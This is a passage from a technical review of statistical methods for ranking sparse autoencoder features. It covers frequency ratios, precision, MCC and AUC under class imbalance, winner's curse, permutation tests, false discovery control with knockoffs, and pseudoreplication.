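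The likelihood ratio handles this much better than Pearson's chi-squared test, the traditional test for comparing two rates. Dunning shows that the two diverge sharply for samples of 100 and 10,000 when the smaller sample contains more occurrences than expected. We can see the effect by comparing Medium with a feature that fires on one of the 100 positive texts and none of the 9,900 negative ones.

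| Feature | Pearson's chi-squared | G² |
|---|---|---|
| Medium (40 of 100, 990 of 9,900) | 96 | 61 |
| Single firing (1 of 100, 0 of 9,900) | 99 | 9.2 |

Pearson's test ranks the feature that fires only once above Medium. But a feature that fires on one text out of 10,000 has a 1% chance of firing on one of the 100 positive texts, so an SAE with thousands of such features will contain many that fire on a positive text by chance.

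Smoothing can also make a dead feature seem to favour one class only because that class is smaller. If we add half a text to every count, the feature's odds become 0.5 / 100.5 on positive texts and 0.5 / 9,900.5 on negative ones, which gives an odds ratio of about 99 and a z of 2.3. We can prevent this by scaling the added counts to the class sizes or, as Ma and colleagues do, by adding the constant to the rates. A dead feature then has a ratio of exactly 1.

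### Firing rates in practice

Some SAE studies avoid these problems by ranking features by the difference in frequency instead of the ratio. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) searched for features that indicate whether a model knows about a person or thing. They asked two Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, movies, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and discarded the rest.

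They then recorded whether each feature was active on the last token of the entity's name, which also rules out length effects. A feature's separation score for known entities is its firing rate on known entities minus its rate on unknown ones, and its score for unknown entities is the reverse.

Ferrando and colleagues looked for general features by computing the score separately for each of the four entity types and ranking features by their lowest score. A feature with differences of 90, 90, 90 and 20 points therefore ranks below one with 60 points for every type, even though its average is higher. This rule also makes an uninformative feature less likely to rank highly, because it would have to score well by chance on all four types. However, the rule discards a feature that responds only to famous songs, no matter how well it separates them.

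A final filter removed features active on more than 2% of random tokens from the Pile, so that the selected features would be specific to entities. The filter resembles the lists of common words that Monroe and colleagues criticise, but it uses measured frequency instead of a judgement about which words carry meaning. Ferrando and colleagues then tested the selected features on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The features for unknown entities fired more often on these titles and those for known entities less often, as expected.

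Jiang and colleagues also subtract firing rates to describe how sets of documents differ. They compute the share of documents on which each feature is active, then keep the features whose shares differ most, up to 200, as long as the difference is above 3 percentage points. A language model relabels these features and condenses them into at most ten statements. For comparisons between chatbots, another language model then checks each statement against every response.

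The cut-off of 3 points excludes Rare and every lucky feature that fires on 0.1% of texts. It is less effective against luck in dense features. With 1,000 documents per set, a feature that fires at random on half of them exceeds 3 points about 9% of the time, so the check at the end matters. The paper's definition of an active document is also unclear, because the main text requires more than one active token and the appendix requires at least one. A feature like Keyword, which fires once per text, would count as active only under the appendix's definition.

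When comparing one chatbot with several others, Jiang and colleagues subtract the highest of the others' rates from that chatbot's rate. If a feature fires on 40% of one chatbot's responses, 38% of a second chatbot's and 10% of everyone else's, the difference is only 2 points and the feature drops out. Chance makes this strict test even stricter by inflating the highest measured rate. With 1,000 responses per chatbot and a feature that fires on half of every chatbot's responses, the highest of nine measured rates will be about 2.3 points too high on average.

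Jiang and colleagues tested the method on text with known differences, using movie descriptions from different genres and chatbot responses that GPT-4o had rewritten in 13 tones. A language model rated how well the top five features matched the true difference, giving 1 for a match, 0.5 for a related description and 0 for an unrelated one. The features averaged 0.75 for genres and 0.80 for tones. GPT-5 scored 0.90 and 0.78 when asked directly for the main difference. The top feature for the action genre was labeled as action-movie plots, but the one for an imaginative tone was labeled as groups gathering to share stories. We can't tell from the firing rates whether that label is poor or the rewriting really had this side effect.

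### What firing rates leave out

All these scores ignore how strongly a feature fires, so the earlier feature that fires equally often in both classes but more strongly on positive texts has a difference of 0 and a ratio of 1.

The Gemma 3 features from Ma and colleagues mentioned earlier had a mean activation of 558 on reasoning text and 417 on other text, where the median was 26. Many of these features were evidently active on both kinds of text, so a frequency ratio with a threshold of zero could have missed some of them.

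Ferrando and colleagues stopped using firing rates when they turned to a subtler question, whether a chat model's features indicate that its next answer will be wrong. They wanted to capture small differences in activation strength, so they ranked features by the t-statistic:

$$t = \frac{\bar{a}_1 - \bar{a}_0}{\sqrt{\dfrac{s_1^2}{n_1} + \dfrac{s_0^2}{n_0}}}$$

Here the positive class is correct answers and the negative class is wrong ones. If both classes have n examples, t equals d × √(n/2), so t ranks features in the same order as d. With unequal classes, dividing each variance by its own class size accounts for the extra noise in the smaller class. In the sample with 100 positive texts, Medium has a t of 6.1 and the feature that fires once has a t of 1.0, although their d values are almost equal.

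In one Gemma chat model, the top feature by this measure separated correct from wrong answers with an AUC of 0.73. In ordinary text, the feature responded to statements that something was unknown or undisclosed, such as the cause of a fire still under investigation.

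## Precision, F1 and correlation scores when one class is rare

Most of the samples so far contain equal numbers of positive and negative texts. A feature chosen on such a sample often goes on to work on text in which the property is rare, and then most of the texts it flags can be false alarms. Precision, the share of flagged texts that are positive, measures this directly. If π is the prevalence, a share πp₁ of all texts is positive and flagged, and a share (1 − π)p₀ is negative and flagged, so

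$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi\,p_1}{\pi\,p_1 + (1-\pi)\,p_0}$$

When the two classes are equally common, Broad has a precision of 0.9 / 1.5 = 60% and Medium 0.4 / 0.5 = 80%. At a prevalence of 1%, their precision falls to 1.5% and 3.9%. Both features have the same AUC of 0.65 at either prevalence, because AUC doesn't depend on prevalence.

Dividing the flagged positives by the flagged negatives gives the same relationship as odds:

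$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}} = \frac{p_1}{p_0} \times \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

The odds that a flagged text is positive are the frequency ratio multiplied by the odds for any text. Ranking on/off features by precision therefore gives the same order as ranking them by the raw frequency ratio, whatever the prevalence. At 1% prevalence, the odds for any text are 1 to 99, and Medium's ratio of 4 raises them to 4 to 99. At this prevalence, a feature needs a ratio of 99 for half of the texts it flags to be positive, and 891 for nine in ten.

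Such ratios are hard to establish on small samples. By the rule of three, a feature that never fires on 1,000 negative texts could still have a p₀ of 0.3%, so we can be confident of a ratio of 99 only if it fires on about 30% of positive texts. Narrow fires on 10% of them. Its precision is 100% in the sample, but would be about 25% if its true p₀ were 0.3% and prevalence were 1%.

The formula also assumes that the firing rates stay the same outside the sample. If Narrow responds to baking and the negative texts were all news articles, it might fire far more often on ordinary web pages, some of which advertise ovens. Adjusting for prevalence can't correct for negative texts that differ from those the feature will later be used on.

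### F1, average precision and MCC

Precision alone can't rank features sensibly, because a feature that fires on one positive text and nothing else scores 100%. The usual partner is recall, the share of positive texts that a feature flags, which for an on/off feature is p₁. F1 is their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

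TP is the number of positive texts the feature flags, FP is the number of negative texts it flags, and FN is the number of positive texts it misses. F1 does not depend on TN, the number of negative texts the feature does not flag.

Average precision covers all thresholds instead of one. We lower the threshold step by step and multiply each increase in recall by the precision at that point:

$$AP = \sum_i (R_i - R_{i-1})\,P_i$$

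In the earlier sample of eight texts, the positive texts had the values 9, 4, 0 and 0 and the negative texts had 5, 0, 0 and 0. At a threshold of 9, recall is 25% and precision is 100%. At 5, recall stays the same, so this threshold adds nothing to the average precision. At 4, recall rises to 50% and precision is 2/3. At 0, recall rises to 100% and precision is 1/2. The average precision is 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 2/3 + 0.5 × 1/2 ≈ 0.67.

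An on/off feature has only two useful thresholds, one that flags the texts where it is active and one that flags every text. Its average precision is therefore p₁ × precision + (1 − p₁) × π, where p₁ is the fraction of positive texts on which the feature is active, π is the fraction of all texts that are positive, and precision is measured at the first threshold.

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) uses all four counts:

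$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \times TN - FP \times FN}{\sqrt{n_1\,n_0\,n_{\text{active}}\,n_{\text{silent}}}}$$

Here n₁ and n₀ are the class sizes, and the other two numbers count the texts on which the feature is active and silent. MCC is the ordinary correlation between two columns of zeros and ones, one for whether the feature is active and one for whether the text is positive. A perfect feature scores 1, an unrelated one about 0, and one that fires on exactly the wrong texts −1. With q as the share of all texts on which the feature is active, we can also write it as

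$$\text{MCC} = (p_1 - p_0)\sqrt{\frac{\pi(1-\pi)}{q(1-q)}}, \qquad q = \pi p_1 + (1-\pi)p_0$$

Each cell in the table gives the value with equal classes, followed by the value at 1% prevalence.

| Feature | Precision | F1 | Average precision | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 60% → 1.5% | 0.72 → 0.03 | 0.59 → 0.014 | 0.35 → 0.06 |
| Medium | 80% → 3.9% | 0.53 → 0.07 | 0.62 → 0.022 | 0.35 → 0.10 |
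| Narrow | 100% → 100% | 0.18 → 0.18 | 0.55 → 0.109 | 0.23 → 0.31 |
| Narrow with p₀ = 0.3% | 97% → 25% | 0.18 → 0.14 | 0.55 → 0.034 | 0.22 → 0.15 |
| Rare | 100% → 100% | 0.01 → 0.01 | 0.50 → 0.015 | 0.05 → 0.07 |
| Flagging every text | 50% → 1% | 0.67 → 0.02 | 0.50 → 0.010 | 0 by convention |

With equal classes, Broad and Medium tie on MCC, and Narrow scores lower. At 1% prevalence, Narrow scores highest by a wide margin, and even Rare scores higher than Broad. The two versions of Narrow differ by three false alarms in 1,000 negative texts. These barely affect the scores in the balanced sample, but at 1% prevalence they halve MCC and cut precision to a quarter.

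The F1 score from flagging every text depends on how common the positive class is. With equal classes, this baseline is 0.67, which is higher than Medium's 0.53, so an F1 of 0.7 is barely better than flagging everything. At 1% prevalence the baseline falls to 0.02, and an F1 of 0.18 is well above it.

Some software overstates average precision for sparse features because it joins the points of the precision-recall curve with straight lines, as for a ROC curve. For Narrow at 1% prevalence, the line runs from 100% precision at 10% recall to 1% precision at full recall, which gives an area of 0.55 instead of 0.11. No threshold achieves the precision along that line, because at least 99% of the texts on which Narrow is inactive are negative. Rare would score 0.51 by the same method, so the stepwise sum is safer.

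MCC is also unreliable when there are few positive texts. For n texts, n × MCC² equals Pearson's chi-squared, which is unreliable when expected counts are small. In the earlier sample of 100 positive and 9,900 negative texts, Medium has an MCC of 0.098, while a feature that fires on a single positive text has an MCC of 0.099.

### Choosing the best threshold for each feature

F1 and MCC need a threshold, and keeping the best score from several thresholds gives an uninformative feature more chances to score well. In a sample of 2,000 texts, the MCC of a feature unrelated to the classes varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√2000 ≈ 0.022. At one fixed threshold, the MCC exceeds 0.05 about 1.3% of the time. If nine thresholds gave independent results, the best MCC would exceed 0.05 about 1 − 0.987⁹ ≈ 11% of the time. The texts above different thresholds on the same feature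 overlap heavily, so the true figure is between 1.3% and 11%.

Searching for the best threshold also gives some features more chances to score well than others. An on/off feature has only one meaningful threshold, while a dense feature whose strength varies flags a different set of texts at each threshold we try. The fair comparison is to choose each feature's threshold on one set of texts and score the feature on another.

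### Two tests with unequal classes

Wu and colleagues calculated F1 for the methods in AxBench with and without 3,600 extra negative texts per concept, choosing the threshold that maximised F1. The extra texts lowered the share of positive texts from about half to about 1% (36 of 3,672).

SAE features performed poorly on the larger test. They didn't gain ground, even though sparse features might be expected to benefit from a test that mostly rewards not activating on negative texts. Two methods that rely on the main direction of variation in the activations, or in the differences between them, got much worse.

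Scoring well on the imbalanced test requires a very low false-positive rate. The features selected by AUC in AxBench fired on very roughly 83% of positive texts. At this prevalence, a feature with that recall can reach an F1 of 0.5 only if it fires on at most 1.5% of negative texts, or about 55 of the 3,636. If Wu and colleagues chose the thresholds on the same texts they scored, their F1 values are somewhat too high, especially with only 36 positive texts. That would affect every method, so it matters less for comparing them.

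Kantamneni and colleagues varied the share of positive examples in each of 113 datasets, using 19 evenly spaced values from 5% to 95%. For each value, they gave the training and test sets the same share. The tasks ranged from spotting front-page headlines to judging whether one sentence follows from another.

Their comparison imitates a researcher who already has five ways to build a classifier from raw activations, such as logistic regression and small neural networks:

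1. Train all five on the dataset, and keep the one with the highest AUC on validation data.
2. Measure its AUC on test data.
3. Repeat both steps with SAE classifiers added to the choice. These use the 16 or 128 features with the largest mean differences, from SAEs of three sizes.
4. Subtract the first test AUC from the second.

This guards against the common mistake of training many SAE classifiers and reporting whichever does best on the test data. Adding the SAE classifiers brought no meaningful improvement on average at any class balance, and the result was the same with a Llama model. The selection step did pick SAE classifiers, and more often at extreme imbalances, so the lack of improvement isn't because they were never picked.

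This is good evidence that SAE features don't make it easier to learn a concept from few positive examples. It is less informative about false alarms, because Kantamneni and colleagues scored everything by AUC, and two classifiers with the same AUC can differ in precision as much as Broad and Medium do. A prevalence of 5% is also higher than that of many rare behaviours. The experiments used one layer for all tasks. If a concept is easier to read at another layer, the choice of layer could hurt a classifier limited to a few features more than one that can combine weak signals from the whole activation vector.

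### Selection rules in MAxBench and SAEfarer

Researchers also rank features directly by MCC or precision. In *MAXBENCH*, Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026) used MCC to select SAE features for concepts with many members, such as animals, countries and days of the week. For each concept, GPT-5 wrote sentences ending with a member of the concept, and the researchers removed that last word. "The country that contains the Great Pyramid of Giza is" would be a positive example for countries. The researchers recorded each feature's value on the last remaining token, converted the values to on or off at each of nine thresholds, and scored each feature by its highest MCC. They used the 16 highest-scoring features in the steering tests.

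The thresholds are quantiles of the feature's values, which can cause problems for sparse features. If they were the 10th to 90th percentiles of all values, all nine thresholds would be zero for a feature active on 5% of texts. If values equal to the threshold count as active, the feature is then active on every text and its MCC is undefined. Counting only values above the threshold avoids this problem.

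MCC also depends on the class balance. Animals in the benchmark fall into six categories of equal size, so a perfect bird feature would fire on a sixth of the animal texts and no others. With equal classes, its MCC is 0.30, and a feature that fires on 60% of animal texts and 30% of unrelated ones gets the same score. At 1% prevalence, the bird feature has an MCC of 0.41 and the other feature 0.06. Someone who wants to find features for single members or categories can therefore use a larger negative class and keep the same formula.

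Appapogu and colleagues list several limitations of the benchmark: it relies on language models as judges, tests a single layer per model, and needs tuning to steer reliably. None of these concerns the MCC rule. The paper's experiments vary the number of selected features and how they are combined, so they can't show whether MCC selects better features than AUC or d.

*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* describes SAEfarer, a tool that ranks features by a form of precision. It is meant to explain the behaviour of a text classifier, such as one that sorts news articles into world, sports, business, and science and technology. For each feature, the tool counts the articles that activate it on at least one token in a confusion matrix, a table of true labels against predicted ones. The user picks a cell, and the tool ranks features by the share of their activating articles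 that fall into it.

Choosing "world" as the true label and allowing any prediction ranks features by their precision for world news. We can also look for features connected with science and technology texts being misclassified as business, by choosing "science and technology" as the true label and "business" as the prediction. Another setting counts all mistakes, whatever the labels.

Mistakes are usually rare, so a feature's precision at picking them out depends heavily on how many texts activate it. A feature active on only one article scores either 0% or 100%, so it helps that the tool lists each feature's activation rate next to its error rate. High error rates also need checking because the labels may be wrong. Some participants in the pilot study found features for which the classifier's mistakes looked reasonable, and the excerpts on screen were too short to tell whether the classifier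 or the label was wrong.

The paper notes that its rankings ignore activation strength, even though weak activations tend to be noisier. One feature in its appendix responds most strongly to nuclear weapons and more weakly to international conflict. Precision calculated from all of that feature's activations would reflect both topics, while its top examples would suggest only nuclear weapons. The paper also cautions that the rankings show correlation with the classifier's predictions rather than causation, and that only five PhD students took part in the evaluation.

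### Whether precision-recall measures are better than AUC

Many researchers recommend precision-recall curves over ROC curves when one class is rare. A standard reference is *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot When Evaluating Binary Classifiers on Imbalanced Datasets* by Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), who simulated classifiers of different quality on balanced and imbalanced samples. The ROC curves looked the same on both, while the precision-recall curves dropped on the imbalanced samples and showed how many of the flagged cases were wrong. Two of the simulated classifiers had similar AUCs, but one made fewer mistakes among its highest-scoring cases, and the precision-recall curves made that difference much easier to see.

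The same effect appears if Medium fires ten times as strongly on the 5% of positive texts most clearly about the topic. A high threshold then flags only those texts. At 1% prevalence, this raises average precision from 0.022 to 0.070, but AUC only from 0.650 to 0.6525. The change is a large improvement for someone who will read the top few hundred texts out of 100,000, and average precision reflects this.

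McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, dispute the general recommendation. Their argument starts from how each measure weighs false alarms. For continuous scores without ties, set the threshold at the score of each positive text in turn, and let FPR be the false positive rate at that threshold and q the share of all texts above it. Averaging over the positive texts gives

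$$1 - \text{AUC} = \text{average of } FPR, \qquad 1 - AP = (1-\pi) \times \text{average of } \frac{FPR}{q}$$

The second equation holds because a share (1 − π)FPR / q of the flagged texts is negative. AUC gives the same weight to every case of a negative text ranked above a positive one, wherever it occurs in the list. Average precision divides by q, so mistakes near the top of the list, where few texts are flagged, lower the score far more than mistakes further down.

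Average precision would have that emphasis even with balanced classes, so imbalance alone is no reason to want it. McDermott and colleagues also warn that it can be unfair. If the positive class is more common in one group of people than in another, improving average precision can improve results for the first group at the expense of the second. A feature search could similarly favour features that detect the form of a behaviour that is easiest to find in one common source of text.

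The two papers' mathematical results are compatible. Saito and Rehmsmeier show that a good AUC can coexist with many false alarms, and McDermott and colleagues show that average precision isn't automatically the better way to compare two models. The choice between the metrics should depend on the intended use. Average precision suits a search in which someone reads flagged texts starting with the highest-scoring. AUC is better for comparing features across datasets with different class balances, or when nobody knows how common the property will be. For a feature with a fixed threshold, precision and recall at the expected prevalence are more informative than either AUC or average precision.

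Giving the negative texts more weight lets us calculate these scores for another prevalence from a balanced sample. With 1,000 texts per class and an expected prevalence of 1%, each negative text counts 99 times, and so does any chance firing on one. If Narrow fired on one of the 1,000 negative texts, its estimated precision would drop from 100% to 50%, so a reliable estimate still needs many more negative texts.

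## High scores by chance among thousands of features

A separation score is estimated from a limited number of texts, and a ranking selects the highest of thousands of these estimates. Even if no feature were related to the property that distinguishes the two classes, the top score could be fairly high by chance.

### How high the best useless feature scores

Take a feature that is unrelated to the classes and never has the same value on two texts. Its AUC varies around 0.5 from sample to sample, with a standard deviation of

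$$\sigma_{\text{AUC}} = \sqrt{\frac{n_1 + n_0 + 1}{12\,n_1 n_0}}$$

The AUC of a useless feature has a standard deviation of √(201 / 120,000) ≈ 0.041 with 100 texts per class and 0.013 with 1,000, so a single useless feature will rarely reach 0.6. But the highest of 16,384 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average about 3.97 standard deviations above the mean. The best of 16,384 useless features should therefore have an AUC of about 0.66 with 100 texts per class and 0.55 with 1,000.

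The top score expected by chance depends much more on the number of texts than on the number of features. With 1,000 texts per class, going from 16,384 features to a million raises it only from 0.55 to 0.56. Features in a real SAE are correlated, so there are fewer independent draws and the top score is slightly lower.

Ties shrink the spread of chance scores, because two texts on which the feature is inactive count as half a win regardless of which text is in which class. If a feature is inactive on a share s of all texts, the variance is about 1 − s³ times its tie-free value. For a feature active on 5% of texts, the standard deviation is √(1 − 0.95³) ≈ 38% of its tie-free value.

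| Share of texts with the feature active | Spread compared with no ties | Expected best AUC of 16,384 useless features, 1,000 texts per class |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0.551 |
| 50% | 94% | 0.548 |
| 5% | 38% | 0.519 |
| 1% | 17% | 0.509 |
| 0.1% | 5% | 0.503 |

Features that reach the top of an AUC ranking by luck therefore tend to be dense. A ranking by frequency ratio favours rare features instead, which is why hundreds of them outranked Medium by chance. Cohen's d has neither bias. With n texts in each class, its standard deviation by chance is about √(2/n) at any firing rate, as long as the feature fires more than a handful of times. Among 16,384 features unrelated to the classes, the highest d should be about 0.18 with 1,000 texts per class and 0.56 with 100, which is a medium effect by Cohen's convention.

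Ma and colleagues required a d of at least 0.3 and an AUC of at least 0.6 on 1,000 texts per class, thresholds well above what chance produces at that sample size. With 100 texts per class, about 120 of 16,384 useless features with no tied values would pass the same AUC cut-off by chance.

### The winner's curse and circular analysis

Selection also inflates the scores of features that do separate the classes, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse. Suppose 100 features each have a true AUC of 0.60, the value they would reach with unlimited texts. With 100 texts per class, their measured AUCs scatter around 0.60 with a standard deviation of about 0.04. The highest of 100 draws lies about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the top-ranked feature will score about 0.70. On new texts, its score will fall back to about 0.60.

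Computing a different score on the same texts doesn't show whether a feature ranked first by chance. A feature that did so on these 200 texts will also have an inflated d and F1 on them.

Neuroscientists ran into this problem earlier because a brain scan measures around 100,000 small volumes of tissue (voxels), and researchers often study only those that respond. The classic paper on the problem, *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, 2009), calls using the same data to choose voxels and to test them "double dipping". It used scans of people who looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether each object was animate or whether it was pleasant.

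1. They selected every voxel that differed between any two conditions, using all the scans.
2. They split the scans into two halves, trained a classifier on one half and tested it on the other.
3. The classifier identified both the kind of object and the judgement task with more than 90% accuracy.
4. They replaced the scans with random numbers, and the accuracy stayed about the same.

The split in step 2 came too late for a proper test, because the test half had already been used to choose the voxels. When Kriegeskorte and colleagues chose the voxels without the test half, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real scans, accuracy for the task also fell to chance, while accuracy for the kind of object dropped to about 75%.

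They also checked the 134 brain-scan papers that five leading journals published in 2008, and found at least one circular analysis in 57 of them. They don't conclude that those papers' main claims were wrong, since the distortion may have been small or may not have affected the main result.

In a second simulation, closer to what an SAE researcher might do, Kriegeskorte and colleagues included a region that was equally active in conditions A and B and inactive in C and D. They located the region by comparing A with D, with a proper correction for the number of voxels, and then compared A with B on the same data. The difference was significant at the 5% level in 20 of 100 runs, when it should have been significant in about five. A researcher makes the same mistake by selecting features that separate recipes from news articles, then using the same recipes to show that the features fire more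 on recipes than on gardening advice. Some of the features will have been selected because they happened to fire often on those particular recipes.

### Scoring the winners on held-out data

The simplest remedy is to rank the features on one set of texts and score the chosen ones on another. The best of many useless features might have an AUC of 0.66 on the 100 texts per class used to select it, but on another 100 per class its AUC would be 0.50, give or take 0.04. Wu and colleagues used separate texts for scoring in AxBench, so the selection didn't inflate their average AUC of 0.917. On the 144 training texts, the best of 16,384 useless features without ties would have an AUC of about 0.69.

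This method assumes that the held-out texts are independent of the first set and that nobody uses them to select features again. A researcher who scores 100 useless features on 100 held-out texts per class and reports only the best one should expect an AUC of 0.60.

Holding out data also leaves fewer texts for ranking the features. Cross-validation reduces this problem by dividing the texts into, for example, five parts and using each part once as the test set. Kriegeskorte and colleagues stress that the selection must be redone each time. Ranking the features once on all the texts and then cross-validating a classifier built from the top 16 repeats the error in their first experiment. When the selection is redone, the five top lists will differ, and a feature that appears in all five is more trustworthy than one that appears in two.

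### Shuffling the labels

A permutation test estimates how high the top score would be if the labels meant nothing. It needs no second set of texts.

1. Shuffle the class labels at random among the texts.
2. Score every feature again with the shuffled labels.
3. Record only the highest score.
4. Repeat this B times.
5. Count how many of the B recorded scores are at least as high as the real top score.

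*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper on false discoveries in this field, gives the standard formula for turning the count into a probability:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \text{number of shuffles that reach the real score}}{B + 1}$$

The added 1 keeps the estimated p-value above zero and the false-positive rate at or below the chosen significance level, for any number of shuffles B. With 20 shuffles the smallest possible p-value is 1/21 ≈ 0.048, and with 100 it is about 0.01. Each shuffle takes little computation because the activations don't change when the labels are shuffled. For AUC, the ranks of the texts don't change either, so each shuffle only requires summing a different set of ranks.

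Recording the highest score across all features after each shuffle of the labels accounts for the number of features. Shuffling also preserves the features' zeros and the correlations between features, so the test doesn't assume a normal distribution. It does assume that if the labels were unrelated to the features, any text could equally well have had any label.

A test based on the top AUC can miss sparse features, because their AUCs vary less by chance than those of dense features. For example, a feature that fires on 7.5% of 1,000 positive texts and 2.5% of 1,000 negative ones has an AUC of 0.525. It would fail the test if the best dense feature reached 0.55 by chance. Yet for a feature that fires on 5% of texts overall, 0.525 is about 5.1 standard deviations above 0.5. Dividing each feature's distance from 0.5 by the standard deviation expected for that feature by chance, before taking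 the maximum, gives sparse features a fair test.

### Bonferroni and the false discovery rate

Another approach starts from a p-value for each feature, the probability that a useless feature would score at least as well. The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable error rate by the number of features. To keep the chance of even one false discovery among 16,384 features to at most 5%, a feature counts as a discovery only if its p-value is below 0.05 / 16,384 ≈ 0.000003.

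For a feature without ties and 1,000 texts per class, this requires an AUC of about 0.56. A feature that never fires on negative texts must fire on at least 20 positive ones, since the two-sided p-value is 2 × 0.5²⁰ ≈ 0.000002 for 20 firings and 2 × 0.5¹⁹ ≈ 0.000004 for 19. Narrow fires on 100 and passes easily. Rare fires on five and fails, as would any feature that fires on less than 2% of the positive texts, however precise it is.

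The Bonferroni correction is valid however the features are correlated, though it is stricter than necessary when the correlations are strong. It requires p-values that are accurate down to a few in a million, so Fisher's exact test is safer for features with few firings.

A researcher who wants a list of candidates may accept some false ones as long as they are a small share. The false discovery rate is the average of that share over repeated experiments. In the notation of Liao, Shi and Xie (2026), in *Knockoffs-based False Discovery Rate Control and Simplification for Deep Neural Networks*,

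$$\text{FDR} = E\left[\frac{V}{V + S}\right]$$

where V is the number of useless features on the list and S the number of real ones, and the fraction counts as zero if the list is empty. The usual way to control it is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest position k at which the p-value is at most kq/m, and keeps the first k features, where q is the target rate. With q = 10% and 100 features kept, the cut-off is 100 × 0.1 / 16,384 ≈ 0.0006, which is 200 times as lenient as Bonferroni. Twelve firings on positive texts and none on negative ones are then enough.

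This procedure assumes that the p-values are independent or positively related in a particular way. A version that holds under any dependence divides the cut-off by a further factor of about 10 for this many features. The guarantee also applies only to the whole list, not to a subset chosen from it later. If 10 of 100 selected features are useless and a researcher discards 80 because their top texts look boring, all 10 could be among the 20 that remain.

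Neither correction is new, but *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of that field, still lists multiple-testing methods for screening thousands of neurons as something statisticians could develop for interpretability.

### Knockoffs

Knockoffs control the false discovery rate by giving every feature a fake competitor. The researcher builds a copy of each feature that has the same correlations with the other features as the original does, but that uses no information from the labels. A classifier then trains on the originals and copies together. With β as an original's weight in the classifier and β̃ as its copy's weight, the feature's score is

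$$W = |\beta| - |\tilde{\beta}|$$

A useless feature is as likely to score below its copy as above it, so its W is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of features with W below −t therefore estimates how many useless ones have W above t. The procedure picks the smallest t for which one plus the number of features below −t is less than q times the number above t.

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied this to an SAE with 32,768 features for one layer of Pythia-70M, a very small language model. The texts were 4,096 sentences from film reviews, labeled by positive or negative sentiment. He kept the 512 features with the highest average activation, built copies from a normal distribution, and trained a logistic regression on all 1,024 columns. At a target rate of 10%, the method selected 129 of the 512 features. He concludes in the preprint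 that these features, about a quarter of the total tested, "genuinely encode" sentiment and that the rest are noise or spurious correlations.

The guarantee requires that swapping any feature with its copy leave the joint distribution of all the columns unchanged. One of the top ten features is zero on 94.8% of sentences, but its copy includes normally distributed noise and is almost never exactly zero, so the two are easy to tell apart. Liao and colleagues mention this "Gaussian surrogate" in their abstract, but write in their list of contributions that the method makes no assumption of normality. The mismatch between features and copies may do little harm for common features, because a regression on thousands of sentences depends mostly on averages and correlations, which the copies do match. It is riskier for rare features. Running the whole method on shuffled labels would show how many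 features it selects when no feature is related to the labels. Liao and colleagues also mention generating knockoffs with neural networks, which requires no assumption about how the features are distributed.

Keeping the most active features didn't use the labels, so it isn't double dipping. But it removed more than 98% of the SAE's features, mostly ones that are rarely active. Seven of the top ten features are active on more than half of the sentences. The lowest mean activation among the ten is 0.098. To match that mean, a feature active on one sentence in a thousand would need a typical value of about 98 when active, while the top-ranked feature's typical active value is only 0.26. The 25% result therefore applies to features that are active unusually often, and Enkhbayar acknowledges that the filter may miss rare but important ones.

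The method also doesn't show that the other 75% are noise. It can miss a real feature because the effect is too weak to detect or because other features in the regression carry the same information. The signs of W suggest that it missed some. W was positive for 332 features and zero or negative for 180. If useless features split evenly between those two groups, about 180 of the positive ones are useless and about 150 are real, more than the 129 that the method selected. The preprint describes the features with the most negative W as "actively misleading", but useless features produce negative values by chance, and the method relies on this to estimate its errors.

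Two further pieces of evidence are circular. Selected and rejected features differ in average W by a Cohen's d of 1.79, but W determined which features were selected. Splitting off the top quarter of pure noise drawn from a normal distribution gives a d of about 2.7. The preprint also reports that the selected features' average W is 5.4 times the rejected features' average absolute W. Normal noise would give a ratio of only about 2, but this ratio also depends on the shape of the distribution.

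The other piece of evidence is the classifier's 77.4% accuracy on its own training sentences. A linear classifier without a penalty, trained on 4,096 sentences with 1,024 columns of pure noise, would be right about 72% of the time on those same sentences. The penalty Enkhbayar used would lower this figure, so the classifier probably did learn something about sentiment, but accuracy on new sentences would have been much clearer evidence.

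The word "genuine" overstates what any such test can establish. Knockoffs can show that a feature is associated with the sentiment labels, but not that the language model uses the feature, as noted in the preprint's limitations section. They also can't show that the feature responds to sentiment rather than to something else that differs between the two classes, such as the kind of film. None of the corrections in this section removes such confounds. The result also comes from one random set of copies, and a second set would probably select somewhat different features.

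### When the texts are not independent

All of these methods except held-out data use the number of observations, and all of them go wrong if dependent observations are treated as independent. Biologists call this mistake pseudoreplication. Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, found it in 12% of the papers in one issue of *Nature Neuroscience* and suspected it in another 36%.

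Tokens are the most obvious case. A thousand texts of 64 tokens give 64,000 feature values per class, but neighbouring tokens share most of their context, so treating them as 64,000 observations makes chance differences look significant. Pooling to one value per text removes this problem, but cutting texts into chunks brings it back. If m chunks come from each text and their values have a correlation of ρ, then n chunks are worth roughly

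$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent texts. With 1,000 chunks per class from 100 texts, and a correlation of 0.5, this is 1,000 / 5.5 ≈ 182. The best of 16,384 useless features without ties would then have an AUC of about 0.62 instead of 0.55.

Shared templates and authors cause the same problem on a larger scale. Suppose the 1,000 positive texts come from ten templates with 100 texts each, and so do the 1,000 negative texts. A feature that responds to a stock phrase in one positive template fires on 100 positive texts and no negative ones. It has the same counts as Narrow, so it easily passes Bonferroni correction and an ordinary permutation test. But it responds to only one template out of 20, and that template had to be in one class or the other, so firing in only one class is weak evidence that the feature tracks the class.

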